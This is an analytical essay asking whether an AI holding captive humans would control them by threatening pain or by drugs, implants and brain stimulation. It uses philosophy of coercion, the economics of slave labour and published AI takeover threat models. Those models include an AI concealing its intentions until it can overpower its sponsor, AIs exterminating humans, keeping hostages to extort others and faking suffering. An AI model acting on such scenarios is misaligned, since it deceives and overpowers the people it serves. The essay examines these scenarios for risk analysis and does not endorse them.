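# Controlling Kept Humans through the Brain Instead of through Pain

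## The question and the terms it needs

Rulers have long got obedience from unwilling people by threatening to hurt them. On 21 October 1949, the novelist Aldous Huxley wrote to George Orwell that he thought rulers would eventually find a more efficient method. Orwell had just published *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which a ruling party holds power through surveillance, fear and torture. Huxley praised the book but doubted its forecast. In the letter, which Letters of Note's *1984 v a brave new world* reprints in full, he wrote that the "boot-on-the-face" probably could not go on indefinitely, because an oligarchy would look for "less arduous and wasteful ways of governing". He believed that within a generation rulers would discover that infant conditioning and "narco-hypnosis", meaning hypnosis made easy by barbiturate sedatives, were more efficient than "clubs and prisons", and would use them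 to make people love their servitude.

Huxley had described such a society seventeen years earlier in *Brave New World*. Its elite keeps the population docile with casual sex and soma, which Open Culture's *Aldous Huxley to George Orwell* describes as a mind-numbing drug. In one scene, the police end a riot without hurting the rioters by spraying soma vapour over the crowd. The rioters start to embrace, though none of them has decided to stop rioting.

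The forecast in Huxley's letter was poor. The generation he allowed for it has passed, and governments still run prisons. He also relied heavily on hypnosis, and *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) says that popular and even philosophical accounts of hypnosis and conditioning almost certainly exaggerate their power wildly. But his argument about efficiency does not depend on these tools, and it also applies to a ruler he did not consider.

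Suppose an artificial intelligence (the controller) held power over living people (kept humans) who could neither leave nor overrule it. Would the controller need to threaten them with pain, or could it get what it wanted by stimulating their brains, drugging them, changing what motivates them, or making them insensitive to pain? If it could, would they suffer less? Both questions assume that humans are kept at all, and an AI with that much power might have no use for them. Huxley's rulers also had a "lust for power" to satisfy. For a controller without that lust, only the efficiency argument would apply, and efficient methods may or may not be gentle.

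There is some reason to expect an AI to try changing people instead of bargaining with them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that an AI system's reward often depends on what humans do, so a system that can influence humans with little effort will often have an incentive to change them. They had recommender systems and chatbots in mind. A system that picks videos, for instance, can gain from making its viewers more predictable. They add that a system may not act on such an incentive because it lacks the data, training or capacity.

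Medicine already has an early form of the equipment. "Closed-loop" devices measure a patient's brain activity and automatically adjust their stimulation in response, whereas a doctor sets the stimulation on older devices. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference*, expect future versions to use machine learning that adapts to the patient, so that an algorithm would continuously control when and how strongly the device stimulates. Some studies suggest that closed-loop devices relieve depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder. This is still far from governing anyone, since doctors implant the devices to treat particular disorders, normally with the patient's consent.

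### Coercion, manipulation and direct control

Most philosophical work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives, one party coerces another if and only if six conditions hold:

1. The coercer aims to keep the victim from choosing a certain action.
2. The coercer communicates a claim to the victim.
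3. According to the claim, if the victim takes the action, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes taking it less desirable to the victim than not taking it.
4. The victim finds the claim credible.
5. The victim does not take the action.
6. Part of the victim's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

The robber's "your money or your life" meets these conditions. The passer-by can still choose to keep the wallet, but the robber has made that option terrible. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a case that fails the last condition, in which the victim believes the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. On Nozick's account, the robber has not coerced this victim, even though he gets the money.

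Pain-based coercion means getting compliance by threatening pain and sometimes inflicting it. A threat works only on someone who can understand it, believe it, dread the outcome and act accordingly. Threatening pain would not work on a person who felt neither pain nor fear, so a controller that relied on pain-based coercion would have a reason to keep its victims able to suffer.

Threats and offers are harder to tell apart in captivity. A threat, unlike an offer, proposes to make someone worse off than some baseline, so the label depends on the baseline chosen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick thought that when the baselines conflict, the victim's own preference should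 decide between them, and since the slave would prefer a world without beatings, the proposal is a threat. Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* (1987) became the standard treatment, reached a similar conclusion by asking whether the proposal would leave the victim worse off than he ought to be. On either view, sparing kept humans a routine punishment in return for work is still coercion by pain.

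David Zimmerman argued that an offer can be coercive even when it improves the recipient's situation. In his example, an employer offers a destitute islander a pittance while preventing anyone from building a boat. The islander is better off taking the wage than starving, but the employer is blocking the better life the islander might have had elsewhere. Kept humans are by definition in the islander's position. If Zimmerman is right, a controller that never hurt them and only rewarded them with small comforts could still be coercing them, as long as they would have done better without its interference. Other philosophers deny that offers can coerce at all.

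Nozick's conditions leave out plain force. Kiener distinguishes "physical" coercion, in which one person acts on another's body, from "volitional" coercion, in which the victim also has to act. Kiener also notes that some writers regard imprisonment as the clearest case of coercion. Force is good at stopping people but usually bad at getting them to do a particular thing. A guard can hold a prisoner still but cannot make the prisoner repair a radio that way, which is one reason captors who want work use threats as well as confinement.

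Joseph Raz distinguished manipulation from coercion by saying that manipulation interferes with how a person chooses and leaves their options unchanged. Suppose, for example, that a daughter tells her father she will spend the holiday with friends, and he guilt-trips her by sighing that he is used to being alone. He has not threatened her, and what he says may even be true, but he has persuaded her by making her feel guiltier than the situation warrants. Philosophers disagree about what unites such tactics. Some think that manipulation bypasses reason, others that it is a kind of trickery, and others that it is pressure too weak to count as coercion. Another popular view is that manipulation is hidden influence, and Carroll and colleagues treat covertness as one of four things to look for in AI systems, along with incentives, intent and harm. The hidden-influence view fits a subliminal advertisement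 better than it fits the guilt trip, because the daughter can probably see what her father is doing.

Direct control means getting compliance by acting on the brain itself, through stimulation, drugs, surgery or genes. *Why Means Matter*, a chapter on the law of interfering with other people's minds, calls an intervention indirect if it is a stimulus the person perceives and direct if it reaches the brain by some other route. Because direct interventions bypass perception, they regularly get past the person's resistance. A guilt trip is indirect, since the person has to hear it and can answer back.

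An everyday case of the direct route comes from *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021). A barista thinks that a regular customer looks low and slips a mild, fast-acting antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. This barista means well and wants nothing in return, but one who did the same thing to get bigger tips would be practising direct control on a small scale. The customer would tip generously, feel fine and have no idea that anything had happened. The effects could also outlast the drug. In a similar example from *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (Douglas, 2026), a person whose gloom has lifted this way develops a passion for model trains over the following days. The person acquires this passion in the ordinary way rather than directly from the drug, but it grows out of a mood that somebody else chose.

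In the free-will literature, "manipulation" usually means reprogramming most of a person's mental states at once, sometimes by neurological engineering, which is direct control in the sense used here. Douglas's term "mental interference" is broader than direct control. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) explains that it covers physical changes to the brain made without consent, but also some purely psychological influences, such as subliminal images and the conditioning built into the loot boxes of computer games. Conditioning reaches people through their eyes and ears, so only the half of Huxley's prediction about barbiturates concerns direct control.

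Controllers can use implants and drugs for coercion as well as for direct control. If a controller threatens to switch on an implanted electrode that causes pain, and the person obeys to avoid the pain, that is coercion. Using a drug to change what someone wants is direct control, but withholding the next dose until the person obeys is coercion. The test is whether compliance depends on a decision that the person makes after weighing the options. Direct control, like force, does not depend on that decision. It appeals to a controller because it might also produce useful actions, which force rarely does.

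### Pain, suffering and welfare

Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, two legal scholars whom Douglas and Forsberg quote, find it strange that inflicting a few seconds of minor bodily pain can be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. They also ask whether governments should be free to use brain technologies that change desires and beliefs "without inflicting pain", and answer that governments obviously should not. A controller that gave up pain would meet a standard that the law takes seriously, but most of the important questions would remain open.

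Pain is a feeling in the body that has a location and a strength. It is normally also unpleasant, and this unpleasantness has its own name, pain affect, because sensing a pain and minding it can be separated. Suffering is any experience that feels bad to the one who has it. A bereaved parent suffers without any injury, and so does a prisoner who is frightened or has had nothing to do for years. Preventing pain would not remove the prisoner's fear or boredom.

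Welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it. Suffering lowers it, but philosophers dispute whether anything besides feeling counts. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) judge a life by what the person is able to be and do, and reject the common practice of scoring it on a single scale of utility. On a view like theirs, a captive who feels cheerful can still have low welfare.

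Neuroscientists also distinguish wanting from liking. Wanting is being driven to pursue something, and liking is enjoying it when it comes. The two usually occur together, but they depend on partly different brain systems. *The Endogenous Opioid System in Compulsive Eating* applies the distinction to food, where the drive to eat a favourite snack can grow without a matching increase in the pleasure of eating it. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, argue that addiction follows this pattern, with the drive to take a drug rising while enjoyment of it stays level or falls. They put "wanting" in quotation marks to distinguish it from a considered wish, because a person can be driven to take a drug while sincerely hoping to quit, and sometimes without noticing the drive. A controller might therefore make people work eagerly for something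 that gives them little or no pleasure, and their eagerness would be poor evidence of how they felt.

### Four possible results

If a controller replaced threats of pain with some form of direct control, the kept human's suffering might actually end. The human would then feel nothing bad in place of the pain and the dread of it, either at the time or afterwards. A defender of direct control would have to show this, and calm behaviour alone would not be enough, because the claim is about what the human experiences.

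The suffering might instead be hidden, continuing without outward signs or without the person remembering it later. An observer or controller who judged only by faces, complaints and recollections could not tell hidden suffering from suffering that had been removed. A controller interested only in compliance would have little reason to find out.

A method could also end pain but cause other suffering, such as craving, sickness, fear or emptiness, perhaps months later. The comparison then has to cover a whole life, since a method that seems merciful at first may not seem so after ten years. It also has to include what the person goes through at the start, such as surgery or the first weeks on a drug.

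The last possibility is a degraded existence, a life that is bad although it does not feel bad. It would lack things such as agency, truth or relationships with other people, yet the person living it might sincerely report being content. People adjust their wishes to what they can get, and philosophers call a preference formed this way, such as a captive's contentment with captivity, an adaptive preference. Brain recordings and better drugs could help to show whether a kept human suffers, but not whether a contented one has a good life, because that depends on what makes a life good.

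A method may have more than one of these results. A drug might remove a prisoner's fear, hide the pain of their untreated illness and leave them with a craving when it wears off.

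## What an AI might keep humans for

A controller's choice between pain and direct control of the brain would depend on what it wanted from the people it kept. People kept to repair a power station would have to be able to think, but people who only had to stay out of the way could be unconscious. Thought experiments, fiction and a few papers describe an AI that keeps humans for their labour, for displays of delight or approval, as specimens to study or trade, as hostages, or just to stop them interfering. These are guesses about agents that do not exist yet, so they are more useful for working out what each aim would require than for predicting which one an AI would have.

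### Labour

A worker has to understand instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and decide what to do about it. A controller that stupefied its workers would lose the abilities it kept them for. Workers can still do these things under threat of pain, and slave owners used such threats to run plantations, though threats also have drawbacks.

It is less clear which feelings would make people work best. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, consider how a superintelligence might design its own workers. They suggest that pain may be the simplest way to guide behaviour, since pain evolved to do this, and that an AI indifferent to suffering might therefore build workers that feel it. They also draw on Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions push a creature towards one specific response, as fear produces an urge to escape,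 while positive emotions encourage open-ended activity such as play, which builds skills. An AI that wanted fixed responses from its workers might therefore give them fear and disgust but very little joy.

Biological humans already have brains that produce both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. If the theory is right, fear would suit routine tasks, and more pleasant emotions would suit tasks that require improvisation. But Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whom Sotala and Gloor cite, warned that nobody can be sure happy minds are the most productive under all conditions. He was writing about digital workers, but the same uncertainty applies to living ones.

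The most developed case for keeping humans for their labour is a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by A. Nobody, who thinks extinction is much more likely but sees one realistic way for people to survive, as caretakers. A severe solar flare or electromagnetic pulse could disable an AI's electronics and robots while leaving people largely unharmed, and people are good at improvising repairs. But A. Nobody concedes that the AI could almost certainly design backup systems that did the job better, which undermines most of the argument.

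Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this concession further in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that human help would only slow down a superintelligence building a power plant or designing an experiment. In chess, a human working with an AI already plays worse than the AI alone. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could get more varied advice, for less energy, by designing a range of AI minds than by keeping humans for their different perspectives, as some people hope it would.

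An AI might still want human labour for a while, before it has enough robots. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario offered as a forecast, an AI in 2028 uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to direct people in every detail of building its factories. It neither hurts nor drugs them. They come for the enormous salaries, and about a year later they realise that they are obsolete. Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of*, likewise argues that a superintelligence has no need to enslave people who already bow to it. The workers in *AI 2027* are not yet kept humans, because nobody has locked them in, and by the time anyone could, the AI has little work left for them.

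### Displays of delight or approval

Yudkowsky and Soares's book also contains a thought experiment about Mink, a chatbot whose makers program it to maximise how much its users chat. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells it. In the simplest version, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a toy example that reality would never match, Mink becomes superintelligent, puts humans in cages and forces them to chat with it around the clock while expressing constant delight.

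Mink's captives need enough of a mind to hold a conversation, but they do not need to be delighted. Threats could make them chat happily while terrified, which would be an extreme form of hidden suffering. A drug that lifted their mood without slurring their speech would work equally well. Since Mink cares only about the chats, it would presumably pick whichever method took fewer resources and was more reliable.

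Yudkowsky and Soares then add complications. With a minor one, Mink prefers synthetic chat partners, so it kills all the humans and talks forever to AIs it has built to be perfectly engaged. With a modest one, nonsense strings such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" set off its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids activate the human reward system more strongly than rewarding activities do, so it spends eternity having other AIs send it nonsense. With a big one, Mink comes to prefer angry partners to happy ones. If such an AI still wanted humans to talk to, it might have a use for pain itself, because hurting people is a good way to make them angry.

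The complications show how far an AI's goals might drift from what its makers trained it to do. Evolution selected humans for having children, yet many now use contraception or join monasteries. One consequence for kept humans is that an AI that wants a display can usually find something that produces it better than a person does.

In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, the ruling AI finds the remaining humans an impediment in mid-2030 and kills them with biological weapons. By 2035 it has replaced them with bioengineered creatures that are "to humans what corgis are to wolves". These creatures sit in office-like rooms, watch readouts of current events and excitedly approve of everything, which satisfies drives that the AI's predecessor picked up in training. The AI doesn't have to threaten or drug them, because it designed them to react this way, and they may well be content.

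If an AI keeps humans for display, how much of a mind they need depends on what it counts as success. Bostrom explored this in *Superintelligence* (2014) with a series of badly worded goals, some of which the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) recounts. An AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their faces into smiles. If its programmers had forbidden it to interfere with facial muscles, it could constantly stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. Neither method would require the person to think or feel anything, and both could produce a smile on someone in agony.

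If the goal is happiness itself, the person must at least be able to feel. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a reprinted excerpt, describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers, shows a delightful personality and earns money. Once it is intelligent enough, it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and reliably. It may hide this idea until it is strong enough to overpower the sponsor. Bostrom grants that the sponsor might not have wanted to become "a grinning idiot", but the AI's goal does not include what the sponsor wants.

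Pain would defeat this AI's purpose, so the sponsor has nothing to fear from threats. But the sponsor would lose nearly everything else in life, and philosophers disagree about whether such happiness is good for anyone. Bostrom also assumes the stimulation would feel delightful, but it might produce only wanting without pleasure.

An AI could want something more demanding, such as a person's considered approval. If the AI produces that approval with an electrode or a threat, it is no longer the person's own view. Only an AI that cared whether the view was the person's own would have a reason to leave the person's mind alone, and neither Mink nor the AI in *AI 2027* cares about that.

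### Quiet custody

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which *Astounding Science Fiction* published in 1947, is about machines that want to protect people. According to Troynovant's *Perfect Servants*, the machines, called "humanoids", will not let the protagonist's wife cook, because kitchens contain knives and hot surfaces. They also forbid her to drive in the country, because human drivers sometimes have accidents, and to read novels, because novels tend to be about unhappy people in danger. When people find this frustrating, the humanoids operate on their brains to remove the impulse to rebel.

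The humanoids don't use pain to control people, because they exist to prevent harm. They turn to surgery because their protection makes people miserable, and miserable people resist. Since they keep people to protect them rather than to use their labour, they have no reason to be careful with the rest of the mind. A person who can no longer plan is easier to protect than one who can, and an unconscious person is easier still.

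In A. Nobody's essay, an AI keeps humans as caretakers, so it wants their labour as well as custody of them. A. Nobody argues that revolts have historically started when people came to believe that an alternative was possible, so the AI should make rebellion unthinkable. It would keep the population as small as possible and make it comfortable, well fed and entertained. Children would grow up knowing no other world, and within a few generations people would police themselves. A. Nobody calls this strategy "engineered contentment" and prefers it to force and to altering brains or genes. In A. Nobody's view, intelligence and creativity emerge from the whole of a person's psychology, so an engineered servant might be unable to improvise in the emergency for which the AI keeps people. An AI that wanted only custody would not have this practical reason to leave brains alone.

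The essay does not entirely follow its own advice. It predicts that the ban on having children freely would cause persistent unrest, and its possible remedies include drugs or genetic changes to suppress the urge to reproduce, though it warns that these too might damage problem-solving. The contentment is also less painless than it sounds. The caretakers would "deeply fear losing AGI-provided comforts" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities at or above human level), and the AI would make them acutely aware of how much worse life could be. They would obey partly out of dread. If the AI let them understand that disobedience would lose them its protection, that would be coercion on Nozick's account. The essay's historical examples, East Germany under its secret police and contemporary North Korea, are also odd models for contentment, and the essay itself says that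 suppressed discontent made such societies unstable.

Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. In his account, they used the brutality mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into "willing servants of their rulers". People do not want to change that much, so the rulers threatened harsh punishment and carried it out on a massive scale to make the threats credible. If Caplan is right, keeping people in custody takes fairly little pain, and terror on that scale comes from wanting their devotion as well.

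Caplan also considered whether such rulers could engineer devotion. The passages he quotes on this in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom* discuss genetic selection, not drugs or electrodes. A moderate regime could use genetic tests to keep people predisposed to critical thinking out of the ruling party. A more ambitious one could sterilise or murder carriers of "anti-party" genes, or use selective abortion. A technologically advanced regime could breed loyal citizens in test tubes and raise them in state orphanages. Caplan worried most that closet sceptics would no longer rise to the top and reform the system, making totalitarianism stable. Genetic selection can't change people who are already alive, so the regime would still have to kill them or hold them down by the old methods until their replacements grew up.

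A sufficiently strong AI might not need contentment, threats or surgery to keep people quiet. In the blog post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that killing humans would be much easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop them from building a rival AI. But one commenter replied that several superintelligent police for every human would use little energy compared with a human body. If that is right, a powerful AI could let its captives resent it, and would have no practical reason to increase or relieve any suffering that confinement caused.

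### Preservation for study or trade

An AI might keep humans as specimens. The robots in *AI 2027* scan the brains of the dead and store the copies for future study or revival. Soares considers it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, who might put the people in a zoo. A commenter on his post wondered why aliens would want a human zoo more than the AI would, and guessed that among many kinds of aliens, some might want one even if most did not.

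An AI that kept humans only as stored scans or frozen bodies would need neither threats nor sedation. If it kept living people to study how they form friendships or settle disputes, it would learn little from subjects it had drugged into agreement, so it would have a reason not to alter their brains. It would have no general reason to spare them pain, and if it were studying fear or grief, it would have a reason to cause those emotions.

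An AI that did not care about humans might still keep them alive because another powerful agent, such as an alien civilisation, would compensate it for doing so. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, discusses this possibility in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). How the AI had to treat humans would depend on what the other agent wanted. An agent that wanted humans to live well would offer less for humans in pain, and perhaps nothing for humans whose personalities the AI had rewritten. One that merely wanted the species to continue might accept humans in either state.

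An AI could keep people alive without preserving the world they live in. Greenblatt notes that an AI with very little motivation to preserve humans could boil the oceans, destroy the biosphere and house the survivors in a shelter.

### Leverage over others

A controller might keep humans as hostages to get something from a third party who cares about them, such as a free human government or another AI. In Nozick's terms, the controller coerces the third party. The kept humans do not have to decide or do anything. The third party only has to believe that they are suffering, or that they will suffer if it refuses.

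Direct control cannot replace pain when a controller uses hostages to threaten a third party, because the threat depends on the hostages' suffering. If the controller made them blissful, nobody would have a reason to make concessions to relieve them. The controller cannot directly control the third party either, because that party is out of its reach, which is why it makes threats. A controller that threatens a child to make a captive parent work could instead drug the parent or stimulate the parent's brain, but it could not do this to a distant government.

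A controller that keeps humans as hostages needs them only to be able to suffer, so it might even make them more sensitive to pain. Sotala and Gloor note that future technologies may make possible worse states of mind than present biology allows. They also describe how an AI could blackmail other agents by mistreating minds or threatening to, and how a civilisation could deliberately create suffering to extort those who want to reduce it. They mainly discuss simulated minds, but a third party might care more about living people, especially its own relatives or citizens.

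Later writers have treated such threats as possible but not likely. Greenblatt finds it unclear why anyone would care about harming a powerless group of humans, but gives threats as one possible reason. The AI might make the threat itself, or another agent might pay it to carry one out, and he expects the outcome for the victims would probably be worse than death. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Soares, suggests that an AI that is still fairly weak may make threats during its takeover, and carry them out, to get humans to back down. At that stage, there are still many free people to threaten. After a complete takeover, only other AIs or aliens would be left to threaten, and threats would work only if they cared about humans and had something the controller wanted.

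A controller could fake the suffering, since the third party responds to what it believes. For example, it could broadcast screams from people who felt nothing. This would fail if the third party could inspect the hostages, and a third party that suspected a trick might demand proof. The threatened harm also doesn't have to be pain. If a government regarded rewiring its citizens' brains as equivalent to killing them, it might give in to the controller's demands to prevent that, and the threat would be direct control itself.

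### Whether an AI would keep anyone

Yudkowsky and Soares think that all of these people would be dead. In *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. They complain that people start from a pleasant outcome, such as a world where AIs keep humans around, and then invent reasons why an AI would want it. The same complaint applies to unpleasant outcomes, because someone who starts by picturing caged humans can always invent a purpose for the cages.

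Soares's post explains why a merely indifferent AI would kill people. The biosphere contains energy that the AI could burn, and if it enclosed the sun to collect sunlight, the Earth would freeze. Humans who had built one superintelligence might build another. He points out that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, even though people did not hate them, and that the remaining horses are there because some people enjoy having them.

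Christiano replies that even a very slight preference for human survival would outweigh what an AI would gain by killing everyone, which he guesses is something like a billionth to a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment and on honouring gods they doubt exist. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50%. Soares replies that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it safe altogether. He also doubts that such care would save actual people. An AI that cared slightly about "something kinda like humans" might build an improved imitation, much as people who preserved nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

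Greenblatt largely agrees with Christiano and puts numbers on each step, though he calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He defines takeover as misaligned AIs, which act egregiously against their developers' intentions, seizing effectively all power. He thinks sparing humans would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He gives about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to spare humans, either because they cared or because someone else compensated them, and about a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that small motivations exist and suffice. He arrives at a 15% chance that industrial expansion causes extinction after allowing for stronger motivations and for AIs that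 do not want to expand quickly.

Killing during the takeover itself and active motives to harm people raise Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects around 35% of people to die, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings total expected deaths to about half of all living people. He had earlier put the chance that the AI kills more than 99% of people at 50%, with a two-thirds chance in that case that it kills everyone, which implies extinction in about a third of takeovers.

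The estimates depend heavily on a guess about how likely AIs are to care even slightly about humans. One reader of Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of the argument but put that chance at no more than 10 to 15%. Nobody has data that would settle the matter. Still, if Greenblatt is roughly right, most survivors would be kept alive because of a slight preference or an outside buyer, and few because they were useful as workers or entertainers. They would be in custody or in a collection, where pain achieves little and a strong controller would not need to alter their brains to hold them.

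In a footnote, Greenblatt says his death toll also includes anyone whom an AI changes without informed consent into an extremely different person, or in a way that the person would consider about as bad as death. His example is an AI that "rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it". He considers this outcome unlikely, but by his definition, if a controller used direct control thoroughly enough, the humans it kept would all count as dead.

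## What threats of pain achieve and what they cost

People have used pain to get work out of other people for thousands of years, and economists have modelled when this is profitable. They assume that whoever makes the threats only compares costs with results. That assumption may suit an AI better than it suited most slave owners, who also acted out of pride and anger. The models do not apply to a controller that wants no labour.

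### Effort and care

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, divided what an owner wants from a worker into effort and care. Hauling ore takes mostly effort, while tending a vineyard also takes care, because a careless worker can ruin vines that took years to grow. He assumed that an owner can supervise workers closely and hurt those who slack, or rely on ordinary rewards, possibly including eventual freedom. His main result is that pain and supervision suit jobs that need effort, and rewards suit jobs that need care.

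Part of the explanation is psychological. Fear causes high arousal, which can help people lift or run but hinders work that requires thought. Fenoaltea notes that anger also makes people more efficient at physical tasks but not at mental ones. *Agency and Anxiety* later built a similar idea, the inverted-U hypothesis, into a standard economic model of employment. According to this hypothesis, some arousal improves performance but too much impairs it.

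Resentful workers can also do damage, and Fenoaltea estimated the value of the property within their reach. In the American South around 1860, the animals, tools, buildings and other assets that a slave could easily harm were worth about $200 per slave, a quarter of an average slave's price. Roman vineyard owners had far more at risk. They had put about 2,000 sesterces of improvements into each iugerum (roughly a quarter of a hectare), and one slave could tend about five iugera. Since a slave cost about 2,000 sesterces, each one worked among improvements worth five times his price. Columella, a Roman writer on farming, advised owners to find an overseer who could manage men without cruelty and to let slaves stay in the infirmary even if they were only pretending to be ill.

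Other evidence fits the theory. At the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, unfree workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pickmen at the seam were all free. Ironworks in Maryland and Virginia seem to have preferred incentive payments to the whip, although the mines there did not. American owners in the 1850s freed about 0.06% of slaves a year. Fenoaltea cites an estimate that Roman owners freed 16,000 a year out of 3 to 4 million between 81 and 49 BC. That rate is roughly seven to nine times as high, but the estimate is based on the supposed yield of a tax. Temin (2001), in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire*, also argues that the frequent freeing of Roman slaves gave them a reason to cooperate with their owners.

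The theory is harder to test than these examples suggest, because someone has to decide which jobs need care. Slave miners in the Chocó region of Colombia won their freedom unusually often, which looks like an exception. Fenoaltea replies that they washed metal out of loose deposits, which takes care, unlike digging at a seam. He may be right, but the theory is difficult to refute if its defenders can reclassify the cases that don't fit. The type of work may also be only one factor. Scheidel (2005), comparing slavery in classical Greece and Roman Italy, lists a society's values among the things that determined where slavery succeeded.

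*Slavery and information* (Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) explains much the same pattern by what owners could see. Where a slave knew far more than the owner about how well the work was going, the owner had to offer rewards, and in both Rome and the Atlantic world slaves in such jobs had better chances of freedom. Careful work is often hard to observe, so the two explanations are difficult to separate in the historical record. They lead to different predictions for an AI that could watch everything. If the problem is what the owner can see, such an AI could use threats to get careful work, but better surveillance would not help if fear itself makes people clumsy and forgetful.

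On Fenoaltea's account, threats would work well for making kept humans dig and carry, but robots would probably take over those jobs early. Threats would work much worse for improvised repairs, which are what the AI keeps humans to do in A. Nobody's imagined scenario.

### Workers with nowhere to go

In *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, Chwe (1990) used a principal–agent model, in which a principal wants work from an agent but cannot directly observe the agent's effort, and so can only reward or punish results. Chwe took the agent's alternatives as fixed and assumed that the agent accepts only arrangements that are, on average, at least as good as those alternatives. Under these assumptions, threatening pain can be rational for the principal, and the people who get hurt are those with bad alternatives. The link between better alternatives and less punishment also depends on the agent disliking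 risk.

Chwe uses this to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers and not adults. An adult who expected a beating could look for another job more easily than a child could. The economist Carolyn Tuttle reports that critics of the early factories attacked their harsh punishments, and Kirby (2014), in *The Ill-Treatment of Working Children*, observes that most histories have implied that physical abuse was common in them. But the contrast between children and adults does not hold everywhere. According to *The Last Legally Beaten Servant in America*, American law once allowed masters to beat free servants as well as slaves, with fists, straps and sometimes whips. That could still fit Chwe's model if those servants had few other places to go, but it means that being an adult did not in itself protect people from beatings.

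Armed groups face a similar problem when they recruit. In *the economics of child soldiering*, Blattman (2010) summarises a theory he developed with Bernd Beber, in which able people know they have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so a group can trick or threaten only less able people into fighting. A summary of wider evidence carried by Equitable Growth similarly reports that violence works best on people with very poor options, and that slavery and serfdom work best when the overlords control the courts or can hunt down runaways.

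Chwe wrote that one person forces another to work by changing what the other would get by refusing, but his model does not let the principal do this. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built the model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* around it. Their worker has no wealth, so the employer cannot impose fines, and only the worker's effort determines how likely the project is to succeed. The employer offers terms and, at the same time, chooses how much to spend on "guns", meaning anything that makes refusal worse, including guards, confiscated identity papers and friendly judges. A worker who refuses gets an outside option minus the harm from the guns. If life elsewhere is worth 10 units and the guns take away 3, the worker will accept any terms worth at least 7. The employer offers a wage for success and, usually, a punishment for failure, set so that the terms are worth exactly 7 to the worker.

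One more unit of guns lets the employer cut the wage for success by one unit. The employer saves that unit only when the project succeeds, so guns save more money when the worker tries harder. The main result is that guns and effort therefore rise together. If guns become cheaper, the employer buys more of them and demands more effort. If the worker's outside option improves, effort becomes more expensive, so the employer settles for less of it and buys fewer guns. The worker then gains from both the better option and the reduced coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that coercion always lowers the combined welfare of employer and worker, whereas in Chwe's model it typically makes the arrangement more efficient.

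Acemoglu and Wolitzky use their model to explain why slaves in the American South were highly productive. The economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman had found this high productivity and taken it as a sign that slavery might be efficient. In the model, the high output comes from employers taking welfare from workers, who lose more than the employers gain.

The model also has to account for two histories that seem to contradict each other. Serfdom in Western Europe declined after the Black Death made labour scarce, but when the population of Eastern Europe fell, serfdom there grew harsher. Scarce labour can raise the price of what workers produce, which makes coercing them more profitable, but it can also raise wages elsewhere, which gives them a better alternative. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that Western serfs had towns to escape to, whereas towns in the East were few and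 weak and Western buyers wanted Eastern crops. This is plausible, but they were explaining outcomes they already knew and did not measure either effect. The evidence on wages is more direct. According to a summary published by Equitable Growth, pay rose when employers found it harder to use force, both on coffee farms in nineteenth-century Puerto Rico and more recently in the Emirates.

Kept humans have no town to escape to. They can still refuse to work, but the controller decides what happens to them if they do, so they lack the main protection that workers have in all of these models. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's version, as force becomes almost free, effort rises towards its maximum, past the point where the extra output is worth the extra toil, and the worker's welfare falls without limit. But the model covers only a single project, so the employer has no reason to keep the worker fit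 for the next one. A controller that needed the same people for twenty years would have a selfish reason to push them less hard.

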